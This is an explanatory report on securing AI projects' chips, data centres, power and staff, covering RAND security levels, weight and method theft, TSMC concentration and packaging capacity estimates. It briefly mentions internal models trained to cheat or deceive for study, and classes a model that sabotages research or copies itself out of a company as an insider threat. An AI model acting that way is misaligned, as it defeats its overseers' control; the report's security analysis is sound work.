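# Securing the AI supply chain: chips, data centres, electricity and research staff

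## What an AI project depends on and how it can be harmed

An AI project is a company or state effort to train and run the most capable AI models, together with the staff, chips, sites and power it needs. Securing its supply chain means protecting all of these against people who would copy, stop or secretly alter them. The work draws on computer security, industrial plant security, power engineering and counter-intelligence (detecting and thwarting spies).

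An AI project depends on chips, data centres, electricity and research staff. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, modelled what a nation needs to build its own AI and listed accelerators (chips built for AI computation), electricity, water, data sets and a skilled workforce. This report groups water with data centres, because it cools the machines, and data sets with the staff who collect and clean them.

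### From chip factory to user

The supply chain for an AI model starts in the factories that make accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC forms the processors on discs of silicon, which are cut into pieces called dies. Advanced packaging then joins the dies with memory to make a working accelerator.

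Builders mount the accelerators in servers and stack the servers in cabinets. Clancy and Naugle point out that the newest AI cabinets give off enough heat to need liquid cooling, so an older data centre may need heavy rebuilding before it can house them. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the largest cost tens of billions of dollars to build.

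The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the New Carlisle site of Anthropic and Amazon as the biggest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

Once chips and power are in place, researchers can train the model by preparing the data, writing the training code and starting a run in which many thousands of accelerators together adjust a vast set of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The operator then loads the weights onto accelerators in a data centre, which use them to answer questions from the public. Users never receive the weights, but the service has to stay online. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American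 research organisation RAND, notes that this limits how far a company can isolate the machines.

A shortage of one input leaves the others idle. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a nation rich in accelerators grows at first, then stalls because it lacks the electricity or water to use them. The inputs also take different amounts of time to add, and a rival can choose which one to attack. The model is qualitative, so it does not estimate how large these effects are.

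### Theft, disruption and covert tampering

Theft means obtaining a copy of something secret without authority. The most obvious target is a model's weights, because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training. RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). At that rate, the training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

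The other target for thieves is algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. Many are short enough to explain in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such methods halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

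Disruption is the loss of chips, sites, power or people, whether for hours or permanently. An attacker can cause it without breaking into a computer or learning any secret, and an accident or a trade embargo can have the same effect.

An attacker can tamper with a chip, a program or the training data without the owner knowing. The system keeps running but can no longer be trusted. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in peacetime for use in a war. Until then the backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it.

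The table gives one example of each harm in each layer.

| Layer | Theft | Disruption | Covert tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | An intruder reads weights from an accelerator's memory | A factory stops and deliveries cease | A chip leaves the factory with a hidden malicious circuit |
| Data centres | An intruder copies the weights from a server | A drone strike closes the site | Altered control software hides a cooling fault |
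| Electricity | Changes in power use reveal what a machine is processing | A failed transformer cuts the supply | Grid equipment arrives with hidden electronics inside |
| Research staff | A researcher describes an unpublished method to an outsider | Threats drive key people from their work | An insider quietly corrupts the training data |

Confidentiality, availability and integrity are long-established concerns in computer security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, sets all three as objectives for the most valuable AI systems. These objectives can conflict. Keeping a second copy of the weights in another city protects a project against the loss of the first, but RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes to theft. At the highest level of secrecy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, the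 restrictions allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

### Why the layers differ from ordinary IT

A normal business that loses a few servers can usually buy replacements or rent capacity elsewhere within days. An AI project has much less room to do this, partly because much of its value is concentrated in a few places. The United States alone has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, but the 86 sites that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Concentration at the top is growing, with the record for power capacity at a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024. A model's weights are even more concentrated, since a file of a few terabytes fits on a handful of commercial drives, and some algorithmic secrets exist only in the heads of a few researchers.

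Harris and Harris (2025) reported in *America's Superintelligence Project* that many critical data centre components were on back-order for years, which makes them slow to replace. Protections are also slow to add. Thiergart and colleagues warn that accelerator makers need years to develop new security features, and that a customer who arrives after the design phase cannot influence them. Secure buildings have similar lead times. Their draft therefore starts with whatever a project must order or build years ahead, even if the project never switches on the full set of protections.

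AI projects also depend on a small number of suppliers. Stanford HAI found that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia's products account for over 60% of total AI computing power. A stoppage at TSMC would disrupt rival projects in several countries at once, and a hidden flaw in a common component could affect just as many. TSMC's US expansion began operating in 2025 and has only started to change this.

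AI projects still face many of the same attacks as ordinary IT systems. RAND expected most security experts to recognise the majority of the 38 attack methods it catalogued. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. A project that leaves these weaknesses unaddressed gains little from more specialised defences.

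### How the subject arose

Companies always had commercial reasons to guard their models. RAND's 2024 report recast this as a national security issue and provided a common vocabulary for discussing it. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and studied only the theft of model weights.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that algorithmic secrets needed strong protection years before weights did, because the laboratories were already developing the methods that later models would depend on. He also argued that only government could provide security against a determined state. The essay reads like a manifesto, and its forecasts of imminent loss to China rest largely on his own judgement.

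Gladstone AI, the firm of Harris and Harris, followed in April 2025 with an investigation based on more than 100 interviews, which extended the concern to sabotage, foreign-made components and power equipment. Clancy and Naugle recall that many of the risks in their model were still hypothetical when they began work in January 2026, but wartime attacks disrupted data centres later that year. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March, and that some customers' data there could not be recovered. Collins (2026) reports in *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* that Ukrainian drones knocked out several data centres of the Russian company Yandex in October.

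### The RAND scale of attackers and security levels

The most widely used part of RAND's report is a pair of matching scales. The operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, rank attacks by how many people and how much time and money are behind them. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank systems by which class of attack they should withstand, so an SL3 system should withstand OC3 attacks.

| Level | Attacker class | Resources behind one operation | Typical cases |
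|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
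| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the strongest states rank highest |

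RAND derived the levels from its catalogue of attacks. Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally assigned the defence against an attack to the lowest level whose matching class scored above 1. It then adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts so that one failed defence would not expose everything. The resulting lists of measures are benchmarks, and a project can reach the same protection by other means.

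The higher security levels come with weaker assurances. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The evidence is also weaker at the higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but they differed much more over OC4 and OC5 attackers, whose operations rarely become public.

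The feasibility scores also refer to a single operation, and the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The leading states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, though they spread these over many targets.

Security levels apply to individual assets, so one project can have several at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale to algorithmic secrets, give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks spies are more likely to want the weights. Both RAND reports are about keeping information secret, so a data centre could meet level 4 for its weights and still have no spare electrical transformer.

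## Choosing what to protect and against whom

Before an AI project can sensibly buy protection, it has to list its assets, rank the attackers who might go after each one, estimate the loss from theft, disruption and covert tampering, and set a security level for each asset. It should then start with whatever takes longest to build. Mistakes in the early steps can get built into the facility itself. Thiergart and colleagues adapt their building rules from the US government's standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Which of those rules a project needs depends on whether it has to guard against only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage and the theft of methods.

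### Assets and attackers

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 to help AI companies reach the top of RAND's scale. They want companies to protect any model that passes a capability threshold, which each company sets for itself, along with research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. They also include the data that goes into a model, since an attacker could poison it, and the model's outputs, since a rival could use them to train a copy. A project's accelerators, buildings, power and staff need protection too, because losing them stops the work even if no secrets leak.

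Companies can easily overlook the models they never release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, recommends a full inventory. Some of these models help with AI research or monitor other models. Others lack the usual safeguards so that staff can test their capabilities, and researchers train a few to cheat or deceive to study the behaviour. A company may never evaluate such a model for dangerous abilities because it doesn't plan to release it. The essay proposes an automatic check on every internal model, covering what it can do, which company systems it can reach and what a thief could do with it.

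RAND's five attacker classes are a starting point for ranking threats, but the ranking differs from asset to asset. Harris and Harris note that Russia lacks the chips and engineers to train a leading model but may have enough hardware to run a stolen one. A defender might therefore rank Russia higher as a threat to weights than to training methods. Intelligence officials also told them that states often train or back criminal groups, so the people behind an apparently ordinary break-in may have better tools than their class suggests.

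Rankings go out of date as well. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours by mid-2026. AI models help attackers work faster and can also be threats themselves. Thiergart and colleagues class a model as an insider threat if it sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the company, though their first draft has no defences specifically against this.

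### Estimating the loss and setting a level

In risk analysis, a protective measure that lowers the chance of a theft from p₀ to p₁ is worth (p₀ − p₁) × L, where L is the loss the theft would cause, and this value can be compared with the measure's price. Suppose a measure cuts the chance from 20% to 5%, and the theft would cost the company $2 billion. The measure is then worth $300 million to the company. If the theft would also do $8 billion of damage to everyone else, the measure is worth $1.5 billion to society, but a company that counts only its own losses will pay no more than $300 million for it. Nevo gives this gap as one of two reasons why the market alone will not provide enough security. The other is competition, since a company that spends heavily on protection loses ground to rivals that do not.

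Real values for these quantities are hard to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to quantify the damage from a stolen method and left that judgement to each company. They describe features a company can consider, such as how many staff need the method, whether outsiders could infer it from the finished product, and how long its advantage will last before rivals discover it for themselves, which can be weeks or years.

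A company might serve one model to the public, be testing a stronger one in-house and have found a cheaper way to train the next.

The served model has to accept requests from the internet. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, left open whether a company could keep serving a model at SL5. A thief could remove the model's safeguards, which is a real loss, but the public can already use most of what the model offers, so the company might settle on SL3.

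A company's unreleased model is more capable than its public one, may lack safeguards and may have access to the systems that train its successors, so theft or tampering would do more damage. It is also easier to isolate, because only staff use it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that any internal model riskier than the company's best public one should be protected against at least OC4 attackers, which means SL4 or higher.

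Researchers carry the training method in their heads, so locking down servers can't contain it, and strong protection means limiting whom they talk to and where they travel. If rivals are likely to find the method within months, SL2 may be enough. A method that will keep its value for years could justify SL4, with only a small team knowing how it works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so the company would gain little by guarding the method at SL4 if it left the resulting model's weights at SL2.

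### The SL5 Task Force's threat model and timetable

The SL5 Task Force plans for attackers in OC5, RAND's highest class, which have the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Few assets would attract that much effort. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company's models to be worth more for the research they do internally than for serving customers, which gives other states a strong reason to steal or disable them.

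In a talk, Thiergart argued separately for preparing against sabotage. If a rival state had already caught up, it would have less to gain from theft, but it could still win by delaying its competitor just as automated research began to accelerate. Thiergart did not claim to know whether the decisive delay would last days, weeks or months. The argument depends on automated research accelerating so sharply that a short interruption matters.

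The first draft deals with facilities, hardware and the workforce because companies cannot add protections in these areas quickly. Shielding against stray radio signals has to go into a building during construction. Staff vetting needs investigators, legal preparation and continued monitoring after hiring. The Task Force wants companies to have all this in place by 2028 or 2029, and then to be able to switch on full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. Later drafts will cover most of the remaining controls, including many already in government standards.

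These dates are goals, and the group sounds doubtful about the timing. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosted the project, judged that SL5 would probably arrive after automated AI research on the default path. Thiergart and colleagues also say they don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether long-distance links between data centres can withstand a determined state. If the links can't, a company may be unable to train one model across several sites. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, so it reflects some knowledge of how AI companies work, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

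### How far to trust the Gladstone investigation

Much of the public case for urgency comes from Harris and Harris's investigation for Gladstone AI. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, AI researchers and data centre executives. In November 2024 they visited a large AI data centre with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals to assess its defences. They later spoke to people responsible for security at other large AI data centres.

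Their best-known judgement is that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all of the leading American laboratories. They also concluded that cheap physical attacks could close a data centre for months. One operator put the cost of such an attack at under $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts, and the site's security lead estimated that recovery would take six months to a year. One special forces operator said that simple, inexpensive additions would stop the cheapest versions.

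The evidence for these judgements varies in strength. Harris and Harris state the claim about penetration as fact in the executive summary, but in the body of the report they attribute it to one former defence official with experience in counter-intelligence. They then advise readers to assume that China knows every algorithmic secret the American laboratories hold, which may be prudent for planning but isn't a finding. They attribute the weaker claim, that laboratory security could not withstand an attack by a state, to dozens of sources. They also cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, which show that theft happens but not that it has happened everywhere.

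Outsiders can check little of this. Almost all the sources are anonymous, and the authors redacted the details of the most serious attacks, even randomising the length of the redactions. There are good reasons for that, but readers can't tell whether the attacks would work or whether the site was typical. Perrigo reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the authors also knew of one theft from a data centre and one failed attempt to disable another, again without names.

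Harris and Harris also have a professional interest in the subject. Perrigo notes that Gladstone advises the US government on AI security. Harris and Harris want intelligence agencies involved in designing secure sites from the start, and many of their interviewees have spent their careers attacking or defending on behalf of states. Perrigo found the report's tone hawkish, though it argues neither for nor against a single national AI project. To its credit, the report includes a former OpenAI researcher's objection to its explanation of why laboratories neglect security, and it acknowledges that security had improved somewhat.

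OpenAI told Perrigo that claims about its unrepaired weaknesses appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had no part in the investigation, took a view closer to its findings. He said that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. The investigation is good evidence that defences were weak and repairs slow in 2024 and early 2025, but poor evidence that China has penetrated every laboratory.

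### Where the laboratories stood in 2026

No public audit has established any laboratory's overall security level. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some still far behind. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, another estimate from before 2026, put OpenAI slightly above SL2 and accepted Google DeepMind's own claim to have reached SL2. It called xAI's claim to be safe from motivated non-state thieves very implausible.

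By mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading companies at roughly SL3, enough to stop criminals and insiders but not states. That suggests progress, although different people made the earlier estimates and a single rating hides differences between assets. The same essay gives reasons to doubt even SL3. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected users. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but an SL3 company should be able to control what its contractors can reach. However, Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure, a rule that machines run only approved programs.

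### What the higher levels cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how each level of protection for methods would affect daily work. The table combines their descriptions with time and cost estimates from Nevo and from an expert whom Harris and Harris interviewed.

| Level | Effect on daily work | Time and money |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Very little; mostly ordinary good practice | Most organisations could act quickly |
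| SL3 | Noticeable limits on devices and on sharing information | Probably achievable within a recognisable company |
| SL4 | Limits on travel, remote work and publication | At least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment" |
| SL5 | Work only at approved sites, possibly with staff living there | New data centres; tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites |

Nevo's figure for SL5 does not show how much of the cost is for security, because the largest ordinary AI data centres also cost tens of billions of dollars.

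How hard a site is to secure also depends on what it has to do. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy, it quoted RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Yet RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators could build a very secure site today with proven technology if it only ran finished models. They would have to accept fixed software, few outside connections and tight limits on physical access. Research teams could hardly work that way because they change their software constantly.

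### Security against speed

The main argument for starting on secure facilities now is that they take a long time to build. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that sometimes it cannot be added later at all. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on sites that will be in use for years. Edouard Harris warned Perrigo that dozens of these sites could become stranded assets because they cannot be converted to the necessary standard. To address worries about speed, Nevo proposes developing the tools and holding them in reserve. Having the option to reach SL5 does not by itself slow research, but a country that waits for an emergency will still be years away from protection. Harris and Harris add that a lead is worth little if a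 rival can copy each advance as it appears.

The race is also an argument against heavy controls. A company that slows its own research may lose its lead as surely as one that lets a rival steal it, and Harris and Harris concede that the two outcomes are equally bad. Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 effort, objects that dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that US security clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to remote sites. Strict protection can also fail. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter. China stole many of the plans for the aircraft, which the United States had spent more than $50 billion designing.

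Anthropic acted on a version of this argument in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company kept its existing protections but turned SL4 from its own commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. It reasoned that if one careful company slows down alone, less careful companies take the lead, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This conclusion is convenient for a company that would rather not pay for SL4, but Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. They argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation that binds everyone, and they worry that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

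The two camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study, experts who stressed the need for strong security and experts who stressed its drawbacks generally didn't deny each other's point. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the disruption in a particular company. Nevo's plan to prepare now and decide later largely resolves this disagreement for buildings and chips, although the money is lost if nobody ever switches the protections on. The plan works less well for people, because a company can't vet its whole research staff in the six months the Task Force allows unless it has begun much earlier, and the checks slow hiring as soon as they begin.

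*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests applying stricter rules to the riskiest internal models first, which would confine the disruption to a few teams and show how bad it is before the rules extend to the whole company. The main number missing from the debate is the size of that disruption, which Thiergart did not estimate. Thiergart's team may provide a practical test. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading laboratories.

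## Securing a supply of chips

An AI project with well-guarded sites still depends on outside companies for new accelerators and replacements for failed ones. Making an accelerator and putting it into a server takes six main steps. Taiwanese companies lead in three of them: fabrication, advanced packaging and server assembly.

### From design to finished server

Nvidia, AMD and Google, all American companies, design accelerators but have no chip factories, so they send their design files to a contract chipmaker. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power.

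Chipmakers print circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of ultraviolet light onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. Carl Zeiss, in Germany, makes their optics.

Fabrication takes several months of repeatedly printing, etching and adding material. TSMC took 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's share was a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Separate estimates from Counterpoint Research put it at 69% in late 2024 and 73% in early 2026, so production is becoming more concentrated despite government efforts to spread it.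 These figures cover all contract-made chips, and TSMC's share of leading AI processors is higher still. AI demand has filled its production lines for the 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre generations (names that no longer match any measurement on the chip).

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korean companies dominate the supply of HBM. SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). These shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

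Advanced packaging then places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin silicon base that carries signals between them. TSMC leads with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and almost all of its capacity was in Taiwan in 2025. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* describes the company's continued expansion there, including one of the world's largest packaging bases around Taibao. According to Tom's Hardware, packaging limits accelerator production more than fabrication does.

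Finally, companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the servers. All three are Taiwanese, though they also have factories abroad. Focus Taiwan reported in September 2026 that one expert expected the high-value work to stay in Taiwan. Production of minor parts can be as concentrated as production of processors. Harris and Harris found that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, the small computers that monitor and control servers. IAPS warns that AI data centres also rely on some components from China, which could withhold them.

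### Theft of chipmaking secrets

In July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC engineers convicted of leaking trade secrets, including details of the 2-nanometre process, TSMC's newest (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). The engineers received ten and six years in prison.

One engineer had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment, and wanted to help it win orders from TSMC, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 in *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). From August 2023, this engineer persuaded former colleagues to open confidential files and photographed the files. The other engineer was still using an unwitting colleague's login in mid-2025. Two serving employees who helped were sentenced to three and two years. A Tokyo Electron employee received a ten-month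 suspended sentence for destroying evidence, according to 謝 in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026). The secrets went to one of TSMC's suppliers, so checks that looked only for foreign spies could easily have missed the leak.

In a separate case that does involve China, prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees in July 2026 for allegedly stealing technology to transfer there. Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, describes it as the first prosecution of its kind. One defendant, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 confidential documents. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, adds that the case grew out of an investigation into a suspected spy network with links to China's military.

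TSMC made similar complaints in lawsuits in 2003 and 2004, alleging that SMIC's founder and several early employees had taken TSMC's methods to the new company. Harris and Harris cite this history and judge that Chinese spies and saboteurs have probably infiltrated TSMC heavily. The court cases show that insiders leak secrets, but they don't establish infiltration on that scale.

Theft of this kind helps rivals make their own chips but does not interrupt an AI project's deliveries. Documents alone are not enough, since SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. The theft also shows that outsiders can recruit people inside TSMC, who might tamper with chips as well as copy files.

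### What could stop the flow

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could end chip fabrication and packaging there. A blockade might do the same without damaging any factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and TSMC needs foreign chemicals, gases and spare parts. Sabotage is a lesser but more immediate danger. Intelligence experts told Harris and Harris that adversaries already carry out a significant amount of low-grade sabotage in the United States, and that they could disrupt supplies from Taiwan even more easily.

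Chip factories also depend on visiting engineers. Lithography machines are so complex that ASML has to provide a full-time team to maintain them, and a factory could slowly fail if that team left. The United States exploited this kind of dependence in October 2022, when it barred Americans from supporting China's most advanced chip factories without a licence.

Earthquakes knock chipmaking machines out of alignment and ruin unfinished wafers. In late July 2026 a strong earthquake struck Kumamoto in Japan, where TSMC has a factory. Focus Taiwan reported that the earthquake would probably have little effect on TSMC's revenue that quarter. A similar earthquake near TSMC's main factories in Taiwan could do far more harm, because the company makes its most advanced chips there.

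China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025. Manufacturers use gallium in efficient power supplies and in the lasers of optical links, and germanium in optical fibre. A shortage might therefore delay a data centre's power supplies and optical links before it delayed the processors.

Chipmakers cool wafers with helium and have few substitutes for it. Before the 2026 Gulf war, Qatar was a leading source of helium and of natural gas for Taiwan's power stations, so the war threatened chipmaking in two ways. TSMC warned in April that higher costs from the war might reduce its profits, but it also raised its revenue forecast, Tom's Hardware reported. In July the company announced another record quarterly profit, according to TechSpot. The war evidently did not halt its production. When Russia's invasion in 2022 cut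 off much of the neon that Ukraine supplied for lithography lasers, chipmakers drew on stocks and found other suppliers.

### How many accelerators America could make without Taiwan

Harris and Harris estimated in April 2025 how many accelerators American factories could produce, counting in units of Nvidia's H100, a model from 2022. They began with TSMC's first Arizona factory, which could reportedly process 20,000 wafers a month. They assumed that 80% of the output would work and that each wafer would hold 60 processors:

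20,000 × 0.80 × 12 × 60 ≈ 11.5 million processors a year

By their figures, that many H100s would draw about 20 gigawatts, including cooling. For packaging, they took TSMC's worldwide capacity as 15,000 wafers a month:

15,000 × 12 × 60 = 10.8 million accelerators a year

Nearly all of that packaging capacity was in Taiwan, so factories in Arizona could make millions of processors but would have to send most of them to Taiwan to be packaged into working accelerators.

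The Arizona figure is a maximum, because it assumes that the factory makes only accelerators. In early 2025 it mostly made iPhone chips. The 80% yield is also optimistic for a processor as large as the H100. Harris and Harris took it partly from a report on an early test chip, and test chips are usually much smaller. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect because it covers more of the wafer. In the simplest model, the share of working chips is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.1, a chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90%, but an H100 processor, at about 8.1 square centimetres, has a yield of 44%. Arizona's maximum would then fall to about 6.4 million a year, although chipmakers can make some defective processors usable by switching off the faulty parts.

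The packaging estimate has two weaknesses that happen to offset each other. It again assumes 60 units per wafer, but the silicon base must hold memory as well as the processor. If the base is about twice the size of the processor, only about 30 fit on a wafer. The estimate's starting capacity may also be too low. Silicon Wire's *TSMC's $56 Billion Year*, an analysis on an anonymous website, reports a target of 120,000 to 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2026, roughly four times the level of late 2024. That implies about 30,000 wafers a month in late 2024, twice Harris and Harris's figure. Doubling the number of wafers and halving the units per wafer leaves the total at 10.8 million.

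The table repeats the calculation with newer capacity figures and 30 accelerators per packaging wafer. The Silicon Wire figures are rough estimates.

| Stage | Wafers a month | H100-class units a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, TSMC Arizona, 2026 | 20,000 | 6.4 to 11.5 million |
| Packaging, TSMC worldwide, start of 2026 | 75,000 to 80,000 | 27 to 29 million |
| Packaging, TSMC worldwide, target for end of 2026 | 120,000 to 130,000 | 43 to 47 million |
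| Packaging, Intel, as of early 2025 | 5,000 | 1.8 million |
| Packaging, Amkor's planned Arizona plant, 2028 | 14,500 | 5.2 million |

The Arizona wafer count stays the same because TSMC's second factory there will not start volume production until the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). But the first factory seems to work well. Wang and Kuo report in *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands* that TSMC's chief executive said the factory's key measures were approaching those of advanced factories in Taiwan.

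If Taiwan's output stopped now, Intel could package fewer than a third of the processors, even using the lower estimate for Arizona. Plants in South Korea might package some of the rest. The packaging figures also assume that no units fail and that there is enough memory. In practice, factories now make fewer but more powerful units, because newer accelerators such as Nvidia's Blackwell combine two large processors in one package.

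### Comparing the remedies

New packaging capacity costs much less than new fabrication capacity. A 2-nanometre factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, according to Tom's Hardware, or $1.25 million to $1.75 million for each wafer of monthly capacity. Silicon Wire puts TSMC's 2026 spending on advanced packaging at $5 billion to $11 billion, and the company planned to add capacity for 40,000 to 55,000 CoWoS wafers a month that year. Each wafer of monthly packaging capacity therefore costs roughly $90,000 to $275,000, at most about a fifth as much. Some of the money pays for other kinds of packaging, and American plants would probably cost more than Taiwanese ones, but the difference is large.

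This makes packaging the better first investment, and Harris and Harris suggest that the US government guarantee purchases from Intel and Amkor to speed it up. It would still take years, because Amkor does not expect to finish building its Arizona plant until 2028. By then the plant would have only about a tenth of the capacity that TSMC was aiming for worldwide. Together, Amkor and Intel could package about 7 million H100-class units a year, enough for the lower estimate of what TSMC's first Arizona factory can make.

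Domestic fabrication is slower and far more expensive. TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 and planned to spend $12 billion there, a figure that has since grown to $265 billion. The plan covers six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, and in July 2026 the company announced several more factories. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reports that the next group of factories could begin to open by early 2029 and describes a long-term goal of at least 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona. TechSpot notes that TSMC has set no timetable for the latest $100 billion. Even if the company meets its goal of making 30% of its most advanced chips in the United States, most of the rest will come from Taiwan.

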